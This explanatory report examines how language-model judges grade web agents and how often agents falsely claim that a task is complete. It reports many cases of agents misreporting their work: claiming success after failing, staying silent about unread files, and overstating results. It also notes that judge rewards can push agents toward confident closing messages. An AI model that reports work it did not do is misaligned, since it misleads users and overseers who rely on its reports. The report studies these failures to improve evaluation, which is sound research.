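# When model judges believe a web agent's own claim that the task is complete

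## What does a model judge see when it grades a web agent?

A web agent is a language model that carries out a task in a browser by clicking, typing and reading pages. Researchers often use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the agent completed the task. The judge reads a record of the run, called the trajectory, and returns a verdict of success or failure. Most trajectories include a lot of the agent's own writing, with a few lines of explanation before each action and a final message in which the agent may well claim that the task is complete. Judges sometimes show deference, which means accepting the agent's account when the page contradicts it or doesn't support it.

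How much a model judge can defer to the agent's claim depends on what the judge is given to read, and designers give their judges very different material.

### One run, from instruction to verdict

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes one complete run. The agent is told to look up the Smart Folio, an iPad accessory, on Apple's website and find the pickup point closest to zip code 90038. At each step it receives a screenshot with numbered boxes that a script has drawn around the links, buttons and text fields, along with the text of those elements. It writes a thought and then an action: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, or jump to a search engine. The browser executes the action and returns the next screenshot. The run ends when the agent issues an ANSWER action or uses up its 15 steps. In the Apple run, the agent issued ANSWER with "Apple Tower Theatre".

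That last message, the final response, may contain an answer, a claim of completion or both. The agent may also use it to admit that the task is unfinished, as in the runs He et al. describe in which the agent issued ANSWER too early.

The judge was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images. It classified whether the agent had completed the task. Its prompt included the task, the agent's final response and the last *k* screenshots, with *k* ranging from one to every screenshot in the run, but not the agent's thoughts or clicks.

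Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, give the general form. A trajectory is the sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

where oᵢ is the observation of the browser at step i, aᵢ is the action and rᵢ is the agent's reasoning for choosing it. The observations come from the browser. The agent writes everything inside the brackets. Each observation holds a screenshot, the page's underlying tree of elements, and an accessibility tree, which is the kind of text outline that screen readers use. Somebody then has to turn all this into a prompt for the judge, and Lù and colleagues note that the result can be anything from a bare list of actions to a second model's digest of every page. Two judges that run on the same model can therefore read quite different records of the same run.

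### Why a model does the grading

Researchers who control the website don't need a model judge. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked its judges against WebArena, a benchmark that runs on its own copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. Each of WebArena's 812 tasks has a handwritten test, which might compare one element of a page with a reference value.

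Automatic tests are harder to use on live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of crowdsourced web tasks, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. A test that looks for a particular URL breaks when the site changes its URLs. Often there is also no fixed answer to test for. Only 22.3% of the questions used by He and colleagues had a stable list of correct answers. The rest were open-ended, had too many right answers, or depended on live data such as flight prices.

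Scripts can also reject correct answers. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the script accepts only those three words. Lù and colleagues found that the official scripts of the benchmarks they studied recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts had labelled successful. People can grade runs instead, and researchers test judges against human labels, but grading by hand is slow. Xue and colleagues used at least two annotators for every run and a third when those two disagreed.

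The judge's verdict has several uses. In a benchmark, the share of runs that the judge passes becomes the agent's success rate. The verdict can also filter training data. In *AgentTrek*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) had an agent follow tutorials from the web, kept the 10,398 runs judged successful, and trained smaller models on them. The verdict can also be a reward. Pan and colleagues used their judge with Reflexion, a method in which an agent that has failed writes down what went wrong and tries again, so the verdict decided whether there was a second attempt. In reinforcement learning, the verdict typically becomes a 1 or a 0 at the end of the run, and training makes the actions in a rewarded run, including the closing message, more likely.

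### What each input can prove

A judge can receive three kinds of material. The agent's account is its final response and the reasoning it writes before each action. The action history is the list of commands the agent issued. The page state is what the browser showed, as screenshots or text.

A final response proves what the agent told the user. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who was at first inclined to credit a run on a task about Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent had reached the right transit authority page and extracted the names of the maps, but it never gave the user the list. Only the final response could reveal that omission. The final response does not prove that what the agent said is true. In another run from the same team, the agent opened the abstract of a paper on image captioning and reported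 a gain of 6.2% on the standard metric, although the abstract gives 2.8%.

An agent's stated reasoning records what it thought it was doing. That helps explain why a run went wrong, but it is second-hand evidence about the page. Xu and colleagues print a failed run in which the agent is trying to book a table in Boston for April 22, and the site's calendar shows October 2024. The agent writes that it will use the "Previous month" button and issues a click on element 517. In its next thought, it writes that it had clicked "Next month". It then tries element 606 and gets an error because the browser cannot find that element. Someone who read only the first thought would believe that the calendar was moving toward April.

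The same run shows the limits of the action history. A list of commands would show the clicks on 517 and 606, but not that one hit the wrong button and the other hit nothing. The list is much better for proving that the agent skipped a step. If the agent never pressed the order button, for example, it has not bought anything. Pan and colleagues give their judge the example of a user who asks for the most-searched items in a shop. If the agent never sorted the items by number of searches, the run has probably failed, however plausible the items look.

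Page state is the only one of the three that the agent does not write, although the agent chooses which pages appear and what text the forms contain. It is the best evidence that an action took effect, but a final screenshot may not show a filter that the agent set several pages earlier. A full set of screenshots can be too much for the judge to process, a problem that Xue and colleagues call token overload. Screenshots of a website leave out the hidden attributes that an accessibility tree contains and whatever the agent later told the user. The judge can also fail to read what is on the page. In one run from Pan and colleagues, an error message showed that the agent's attempt to fork a code repository had failed, but every judge they tried missed it.

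### Answers and changed pages

Whether a judge needs the agent's final response depends on what the user asked for. Pan and colleagues' prompt for web tasks divides them into information seeking, site navigation and content modification. For information seeking, the response must contain the information or state that it is not available. For the other two, they tell the judge to check the action history and the final page, with "No need to consider the bot's response."

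This reasoning is sound. When a task asks for an answer, the agent's final response is the product, and a judge that can't see it can establish at most that the answer was on the screen at some point. Such a judge would have had no grounds to fail the Brooklyn run. When a task asks for a change to a website, such as an order, a posted comment or a new setting, the change exists there whether or not the agent mentions it, so the agent's claim to have made it adds little. The same is true of navigation tasks, where the judge can check whether the page the user wanted is open at the end.

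For many tasks, a judge could ignore the agent's prose and lose little useful information. But some sites return to the home page after a form goes through, so the last screenshot shows neither success nor failure. Other tasks ask for both an action and an answer, such as making a booking and reporting its confirmation number.

Ignoring the agent's claim would not remove every error. Lù and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent puts Cocoa Puffs in the cart, stops, and tells the user that it has found the cereal. The judge wrongly passes this page-changing task, writing that the agent "identified and purchased" the cereal. This is hardly deference, because the agent never claims to have bought anything.

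### Six judges and their inputs

The table lists what six published judges read besides the task itself. This report has already mentioned the judges from WebVoyager, Pan and colleagues, AgentTrek and AgentRewardBench. The other two are WebJudge, by Xue and colleagues, and the Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues. The Universal Verifier grades each run against a rubric, a list of criteria drawn from the task.

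| Judge | Final response | Stated reasoning | Action history | Page state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge (He and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Last *k* screenshots, up to all of them |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Final screenshot, or a caption of it |
| AgentTrek judge (Xu and colleagues) | No separate field | Yes | Yes | None |
| WebJudge (Xue and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Screenshots that score as relevant to the task |
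| AgentRewardBench judge (Lù and colleagues) | No separate field | Yes | Yes, with the URL at each step | Final accessibility tree or final screenshot |
| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Most relevant screenshots for each criterion |

Some of these entries differ from what later papers report. Xue and colleagues say the AgentTrek judge receives screenshots, but the AgentTrek paper lists only the task description, the actions and the reasoning, and its printed prompt has no place for an image. Lù and colleagues say Pan and colleagues' judge reads the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, but the original prompt includes the action history without the thoughts. That prompt has a slot for the agent's response in the screenshot version but not in the caption version, although the caption version's instructions still specify what the response must contain.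 "No separate field" means that a closing message could reach the judge only within the actions or the reasoning. For the Universal Verifier, the comparison of inputs that Rosset and colleagues print has no column for stated reasoning.

AgentTrek is the extreme case because everything its judge reads, apart from the task and the grading instructions, comes from the agent. Xu and colleagues explain in the prompt that the reasoning shows "the observation and thought of the agent", so the judge relies on the agent's description of the page instead of the page itself. Their pass mark is also lenient. A run can succeed if the agent did most things right but forgot to save the change at the end. If the task was to change a page, that page may not have changed.

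WebJudge, by contrast, receives neither the agent's stated reasoning nor its final response. Xue and colleagues left out the reasoning because some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, do not reveal it. They left out the final response partly because some agents return none, and partly because they had seen that final responses often contain hallucinations, which made the verdicts worse. The Brooklyn run illustrates the drawback of this choice. Rosset and colleagues include the final response but give the screenshots precedence wherever the two conflict.

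### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers compare such designs by checking the judge's verdicts against human labels. In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs, 30 of which succeed, and a judge grades them as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Run failed | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, here 21 of 70, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it fails, here 3 of 30, or 10%. Recall is the share of successful runs that it passes, here 90%, and equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, here 27 of 48, or 56%.

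Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 76%, only six points above the 70% that a judge would score by failing every run. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that failed every run would get a kappa of zero. The actual judge passes 48% of runs and the human labels pass 30%, so if the two were unrelated they would agree on 0.48 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.70 = 0.508 of the runs. Kappa is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds this chance level, divided by the largest possible excess. That gives (0.76 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or about 0.51.

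The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the shortfall in precision. In the example, the judge passes 30% of failed runs, but 44% of the runs it passes are failures. The gap widens as the agent gets weaker. If only 10 of the 100 runs succeed and both error rates stay the same, the judge passes 9 good runs and 27 bad ones, and precision drops to 25%. An agent early in its training may well succeed this rarely.

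Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how the judge is used. When it scores a benchmark, the judge in the table gives a 48% success rate to an agent whose true rate is 30%. When it filters training data, 21 of the 48 runs it accepts are failures, which is why Lù and colleagues use precision as their main measure. When a judge decides whether an agent should retry, Pan and colleagues found in preliminary work that false negatives did more damage, because an agent that has to repeat a run it had already completed nearly always fails the second time, while a false positive only means the agent misses a chance to retry.

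When a judge believes an agent's false claim of success, the error is counted as a false positive, as are errors from misread screenshots and overlooked instructions, so the total alone is not enough to tell how many come from each cause. The cause matters if the judge's verdict is used as a reward. Random misreadings add noise to training, but errors that favour runs with a confident closing message would push the agent towards writing such messages, whether or not it had done the task.

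## How much is an agent's report of success worth as evidence?

A judge may have good reason to believe an agent's closing message, because the agent has been through every page of the run, while the judge may see only one screenshot. If agents reported failure whenever they failed, a claim of success would be good evidence.

How much weight depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of runs that succeed, *t* the share of successful runs in which the agent claims success, and *f* the share of failed runs in which it makes the same claim. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a run succeeded, given that the agent says it did:

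P(success | claim) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are equal, the answer is *p*, and the claim gives the judge no information. The calculation amounts to treating the agent as the judge of its own run, with *t* as its recall, *f* as its false positive rate, and the result as its precision.

### 160 runs and no admitted failure

In a small 2026 study, one developer ran a browser agent 160 times, twenty for each combination of four tasks and two models. After each run, a script checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. The table shows how many of each twenty runs failed even though the agent reported success.

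| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Count elements | 18 | 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
| Delete until one is left | 12 | 2 |

That makes 91 false reports of success. In five more runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, the agent ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion. The other 64 runs passed. The agent did not report failure in any run.

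Of the 160 runs, 64 passed, so *p* is 40%. If every passing run also ended in a claim of success, *t* is 1. Of the 96 failed runs, 91 ended in the same claim, so *f* is 95%. A report of success therefore raises the chance that a run passed from 40% to 64/155, or about 41%. Knowing the task would help a judge far more than knowing what the agent said, because all 40 login runs passed and only one of the 40 runs with dynamic controls did.

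The exception was a separate test in which the developer cleared the browser's cookies and forced a reload halfway through the task, which ended the session. Mistral Small reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs, noting that the login page had come back. Perhaps agents admit failures that are obvious on the page but miss less visible ones.

A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof that it was logged in, and then clicked the link, logging itself out. Its closing message cited the "Login" link, now back on the page, as the sign of success. In 34 of 89 login runs, Llama failed but reported success. The rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions with the same prompt.

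This evidence is weak because one person wrote the test software, ran it and reported the results, and nobody else has replicated them. The tasks are also easy, and different tasks would change both *p* and *f*. The 41% is better read as a worked example than as an estimate for web agents in general.

If the agents had completed the same number of tasks but admitted 80 of their 96 failures, only 16 false reports would remain and *f* would fall to one in six. A report of success would then be right in 64 of 80 cases, so it would raise the estimated chance of success from 40% to 80%.

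### Larger counts for browser and desktop agents

Few published studies count false reports by browser agents. The largest found for this report is *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, by Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026). They ran each of 519 tasks twice on websites they hosted, once on the normal site and once with an added obstacle, such as a decoy record, a temporary server error or a save that silently fails. They scored each run on the data stored on the server, regardless of what the agent claimed. The table shows results on the altered sites for six agents that read pages as text.

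| Model | Share of all runs that succeeded | Share of runs declared finished that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 44.5% | 46% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 42.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 15% |
| Opus-4.7 | 31.6% | 45% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 28.1% | 42% |

The two Gemini and two GPT agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their declarations could not separate successful runs from failed ones. Opus-4.7 and Sonnet-4.6 declared only about 65% finished, and their declarations carry some information. Their remaining runs ended without a declaration because the agent ran out of steps or time or the software hit an error, not because the agent admitted failure.

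These figures are an imperfect measure of false claims because an agent can declare a run finished without claiming that it succeeded. Yin and colleagues therefore searched the agents' final thoughts for words such as "saved", "submitted" and "confirmed". Across these six agents and three that work from screenshots, they classified 3,037 failures. In 1,454 of them, the agent declared the run finished with a required change missing and used one of these words. A keyword search is crude, but it suggests that nearly half of the classified failures came with something like a claim of success.

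Some of the sites were also built to mislead. In 504 of the 3,114 altered runs, the site returned a forged success response and changed nothing on the server, and 70% of those runs failed. In one of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a product return, received the forged response and declared the run finished at step 5 without reopening the order to check its status. Its report matched the site's response. A judge reading the screenshots would probably have been fooled too, because they wouldn't have shown the order's actual status.

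Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, report a similar count on tasks without planted obstacles. In their system, ParaGUI, a planner model splits a task among several workers, each operating its own desktop. ParaGUI passed 108 of 233 web, file and office tasks. It reported success in 111 of the 125 failures, and in the other 14 it either gave up explicitly or ran out of budget. If it reported success on every task it passed, a report of success raises the chance that it passed the task from 46% to 49%.

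Yu and colleagues also traced each of the 111 false reports to a main cause. In 59, a worker made an error on the screen, such as misreading a value or clicking the wrong thing. Another 33 came from the planner dividing the task badly or combining the results wrongly. Only the remaining 19 were premature claims, where a worker reported success on a task it had not solved. So most of these false reports began as ordinary mistakes that the system failed to notice. ParaGUI's planner is in the same position as a judge that sees no screenshots. In one run, all four workers reported success and the planner answered "Done", but the checking script rejected the saved files.

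### Agents that admit more of their failures

Reports are worth more in some settings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a script then checks the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 with an honest admission or a handover, and 361 with an ambiguous message. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human labels agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

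These agents succeeded in 82% of runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, such a claim raises the chance that the run succeeded to 93%, or to 89% if the ambiguous messages also count as claims. The agent's report is therefore useful evidence here, although its value varies a lot by model. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so in 79%. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

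The setting may also matter. False claims made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. An agent may be less likely to claim that a repair worked when the customer can see that it didn't. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since just one domain allowed such checks, with 15 false claims.

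High success rates can also make trusting an agent's claims look more reliable than it is. A judge that passes every run in which the agent claims success, and fails the rest, would be right on between 90% and 94% of the tau2-bench runs, depending on how it treats the ambiguous messages, but on only 43% of the runs in the 160-run browser study. Its high accuracy on tau2-bench comes mostly from the agents' ability to do the tasks, and it would still pass between 36% and 56% of the failed runs there.

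Advani's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps and record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished, so their reports gave no evidence of the outcome and Advani excluded them. Agents with the other two designs recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani leaves open whether the findings extend to web navigation.

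### False reports when nothing blocks the agent

Agents can make false reports even without misleading websites or hard-to-read screens. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents sets of files to review. The tools worked, and the files were small enough in total for each model to read them all. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

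In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of those runs, said nothing about the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. The share that misled the user, by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Even if every agent that touched all the files claimed a complete review, such claims would have been true at most 47% of the time, compared with the 32% of all runs in which the agent touched every file.

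These agents had the record of their own tool calls and still misreported it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, though they did not test this. They built the scenarios to demand thorough reading, and the agents reviewed files rather than browsing the web, so the rates may not hold for web agents.

A false report can consist largely of true statements. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), one agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, so the work never reached it. Overstatements of success, such as this one, made up 69.3% of the false claims in that study, though this percentage isn't the probability that any one report is false.

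According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic also measures "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task, so the rates above may overstate the problem for newer models. But weighing a web agent's claim of success requires knowing how often it makes that claim after failing a browser task, and a general comparison between models doesn't show this.

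### Two false answers from a web agent

Some final responses include details that a judge can check. Xue and colleagues quote two responses from Browser Use, an open-source web agent, as examples of the hallucinations they blame for many of the WebVoyager judge's false positives.

One task asked for Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The agent announced that it had found some and listed a 2017 Honda Civic in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and a 2022 Civic in Murrieta, California. Neither is near Kentwood, so a judge with a rough knowledge of American geography could reject this answer without seeing a screenshot.

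The other task asked for the most recent full-time medical health and safety jobs in the United States that required one to three years of experience. The agent presented a list as "the most recent", but it had never sorted the results by date. The answer is internally consistent, and the first job on the list could happen to be the newest. A judge has to check the agent's actions on the site to see that it had no basis for its claim.

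## How much does accuracy change when the final response is shown or hidden?

If final responses like these mislead judges, one possible remedy is to leave them out of the judge's prompt. In the closest thing to a controlled test on screen tasks, this removed about four in ten of the judge's false positives, but also about one in six of its correct passes. That test used desktop software and a fairly weak judge, and experiments in other settings found no clear effect.

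A clean test would have one judge score the same agent runs twice with the same prompt, changing only whether it sees the final response. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a web-agent benchmark. Three studies come close, but they cover desktop tasks, code and customer service. The rest of the evidence compares web judges that differ in several ways at once.

### A near-clean test on desktop tasks

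In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents that operate a computer from screenshots, using a judge's verdict as the reward. To decide what the judge should read, they hand-labelled a random sample of runs by UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an open agent model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that reads images, then judged the runs from all their screenshots, with and without the agent's response. The team also trained a separate agent on the rewards from each version of the judge.

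| What the judge read | Precision | Recall | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the response | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |

Precision and recall are enough to work out how the errors moved. The number of failed runs that a judge passes equals the number of successful runs it passes, multiplied by (1 − precision) / precision. For every 100 successful runs in the sample, that gives

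- with the response: 74.5 × 0.557 / 0.443 ≈ 94 failed runs passed
- without it: 61.7 × 0.463 / 0.537 ≈ 53 failed runs passed

For every 100 successful runs, hiding the response prevented about 40 false positives but lost about 13 correct passes, a net reduction of about 28 errors. The gain in accuracy depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 30% of the runs succeeded, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points.

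Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm. Yang and colleagues think false positives do more damage in training, because the agent learns which actions to repeat from a positive reward and learns much less from a negative one. Their training results support this only weakly. The two agents finished 1.6 points apart, and repeated evaluations of a single UI-TARS agent on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of about one point.

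When the judge saw only the last screenshot and no response, its precision was 47.5% and its recall 40.4%. Giving it the earlier screenshots improved both figures, but giving it the response as well raised recall and lowered precision.

This test has two weaknesses as evidence about web agents. Only some of the tasks were web tasks, because the trained agents worked in an email client and a video player as well as the Chrome browser. Yang and colleagues also do not define "response" as the closing message alone, so it may include the reasoning that the agent writes at each step. If so, the figures overstate the effect of the final response alone.

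### No clear effect on judges of code and customer service

The best-controlled experiment is on coding agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, showed three judges patches that 21 agents had written for 100 software issues. Each judge saw each patch in three prompts, one with the agent's final message, one with an unrelated message as a placebo, and one with no message. The software's test suite had already shown whether each patch worked.

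Contrary to Li's prediction, the main test showed no sign that the agent's message made any of the three judges accept more failed patches (the adjusted p-values were all 1.0). The test compared the version containing the agent's message with the version containing neither message.

These judges often passed failed patches even without seeing the agent's final response. In Li's main experiment, where they read only the issue and the patch, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each passed about 66% of a typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%.

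Li's results may differ from *ZeroGUI*'s because a patch is the agent's entire product, so the judge can compare the agent's message with the code line by line. Screenshots are a partial record, and a judge that cannot see whether a form was saved has more reason to rely on the agent's claim. But Li's judges were also newer models, which may be less influenced by a confident summary.

Advani tried the same removal on the customer-service runs from tau2-bench. Five judges graded about 300 conversations, once in full and once without the agent's closing message. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, with or without the closing message.

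The final message could still influence judges without changing the AUROC. Every false success ends in a claim of completion, by definition, and most real successes presumably do too. If the claim makes a judge more lenient toward both, the judge passes more failed runs but ranks them all in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Advani found signs of such a shift. Judges scored runs containing assertive wording 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

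The closing message is also only one of many the agent writes in a conversation. Advani trained simple text classifiers to separate false successes from real ones. A classifier that read only the closing message reached an AUROC of 0.934, and one that read everything else reached 0.924. Removing the closing message therefore leaves most of the useful clues in place, and probably most of the misleading ones.

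### WebJudge against the WebVoyager judge

Comparing web judges gives only indirect evidence, because no two of them differ solely in whether they receive the agent's final response. The most cited comparison is between the WebVoyager judge, which receives it, and WebJudge, which doesn't.

He et al. (2024) reported that WebVoyager's GPT-4V judge agreed with human labels on 85.3% of 300 tasks (kappa 0.70) when it saw the agent's final response and all the screenshots. When it saw the response and only the last screenshot, agreement fell to 75.3%, and the share of runs it passed fell from 58.3% to 47.7%. A judge that simply accepted the agent's claim would have passed about as many runs in both conditions, so GPT-4V seems to have withheld some passes when the screenshots gave it little evidence.

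Those figures are out of date. They come from a 2024 judge grading a 2024 agent on fairly easy tasks. Xue and colleagues later wrote a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results, and it completed 51 of 100 tasks sampled from the same benchmark.

Xue and colleagues then compared judges on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With GPT-4o, the WebVoyager judge agreed with human labels 73.9% of the time and WebJudge 83.6%. With o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, the figures were 78.7% and 85.7%. WebJudge's averages cover six agents, but the WebVoyager judge's cover only five, because SeeAct returns no final response for it to read. On those five, WebJudge's agreement rate was 9.1 points higher with GPT-4o and 7.0 points higher with o4-mini.

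Xue and colleagues name hallucinated responses, which WebJudge never reads, as a primary cause of the WebVoyager judge's low agreement. They add that WebJudge is less exposed to self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own output, because it reads mainly screenshots and little model-written text.

Their explanation is plausible, and the two hallucinated answers from Browser Use fit it. But WebJudge has other advantages. It receives the action history, which the WebVoyager judge does not. It selects the relevant screenshots, while the WebVoyager judge receives all of them, often more than 100 for runs by OpenAI's Operator. WebJudge also lists the task's requirements first and then applies strict rules to them. A run fails if the price filter is wider or narrower than the user asked for, or if the user asked for the "most recent" item and the agent didn't use the site's sort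 function. The sorting rule alone would fail the run on medical safety jobs, whatever the agent claimed.

Results for two other judges in the same comparison suggest that these differences matter. Agreement with the labels doesn't consistently track whether a judge receives the response. Pan and colleagues' judge receives the response and only the final screenshot, yet with GPT-4o it agreed with the labels 79.4% of the time, more often than the WebVoyager judge. AgentTrek's judge has no field for the final response and had the lowest agreement, 66.9% on the three agents it graded.

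The human labels may also favour WebJudge, because the annotators worked from the task description, action history and screenshots, the same materials WebJudge receives. If an agent reached the right page but reported the wrong number, the annotators could have marked the run as a success, and a judge that read the answer and failed the run would count as mistaken. But such cases would add false negatives to the WebVoyager judge's record, so they can't explain the false positives that Xue and colleagues describe.

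### The same two judges on a stronger model

In 2026, Rosset and colleagues published CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled runs that separates false positives from false negatives. They also reran both judges on the same newer model, GPT-5.2.

All 246 runs come from Fara-7B, a small browser agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark. Annotators hired through Browserbase, two per run, labelled the other 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web. Every run has one label for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they asked for. The table uses the second label and shows the in-house figure before the slash and the Browserbase figure after it.

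| Judge | Model | Sees final response | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | Yes | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | No | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | No | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
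| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

In the first two rows, WebJudge's false positive rate is about 20 points lower than the other judge's on both sets, but the two judges run on different models, so hiding the response may not explain all of the gap. When both judges use GPT-5.2, the gap shrinks to three points on one set and two on the other.

The remaining gap is only about two runs on each set. The published rates imply that about 59 of the in-house runs and 89 of the Browserbase runs were failures. On GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge passed about 6 of the in-house failures and 25 of the Browserbase failures, while WebJudge passed about 4 and 23. But WebJudge rejected more good runs, roughly 46 of 81 in the in-house set compared with 36 for the WebVoyager judge. The WebVoyager judge, which reads the response, therefore has the higher kappa on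 both sets, though the difference on the Browserbase set is due to a handful of runs.

On this evidence, hiding the response is a poor remedy when the judge is a strong model, because it is associated with hardly any reduction in false positives and a noticeable loss of recall. But the two judges also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the response. The WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2 might have passed even fewer failed runs without the response, but nobody has tested this.

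Some of the improvement with GPT-5.2 comes from stricter judging overall, so the figures don't show that it is better at detecting false claims in particular. On the in-house set, using GPT-5.2 cut the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44.

The Universal Verifier provides stronger evidence against hiding the final response. It reads the response and checks it against the screenshots, and it has the lowest false positive rates in the table. When Rosset and colleagues ran it with an older model, o4-mini, on the in-house runs, its false positive rate was 0.15 and its false negative rate was 0.25. WebJudge, which used the same model but didn't see the response, had rates of 0.22 and 0.33. A judge that reads the agent's claim can evidently make fewer errors of both kinds than one that doesn't.

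In Rosset and colleagues' figures for the in-house set, the underlying model appears to affect false positives more than the judge's design does, although they attribute the Universal Verifier's lead to its design. The WebVoyager judge has a false positive rate of 0.45 on GPT-4o. Switching the model to GPT-5.2 lowers the rate to 0.10, while keeping GPT-4o and switching to the Universal Verifier's design lowers it only to 0.36. The design helps more with false negatives. On GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier rejects 32% of the successful in-house runs, compared with 44% for the WebVoyager judge. This advantage disappears on the Browserbase runs, where the Universal Verifier gets its low false positive rate partly by rejecting more successful runs.

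The same team built the Universal Verifier and the benchmark. The verifier's lead designer refined it over 32 experiments, scoring the versions against human labels on the in-house runs, so the results on that set come partly from data used to develop the verifier. The verifier could also have influenced the Browserbase labels. Annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and could change their judgements, and the table uses the labels from after this step. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

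Measured against the labels that annotators gave before seeing its verdict, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of only 0.39 and failed 62% of the runs that they considered successful. Its false positive rate was still just 0.05, so these initial labels support the claim that it rarely passes a failed run. The claim that it is accurate overall depends much more on the labels that annotators gave after seeing the verdict.

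### Rescoring whole benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues also regraded thousands of runs on three benchmarks with the Universal Verifier. The table compares the success rates from the Universal Verifier with those from each benchmark's own judge. The GPT-5 agent works from screenshots with numbered elements, much like the original WebVoyager agent.

| Benchmark | Agent | Own judge | Universal Verifier |
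|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
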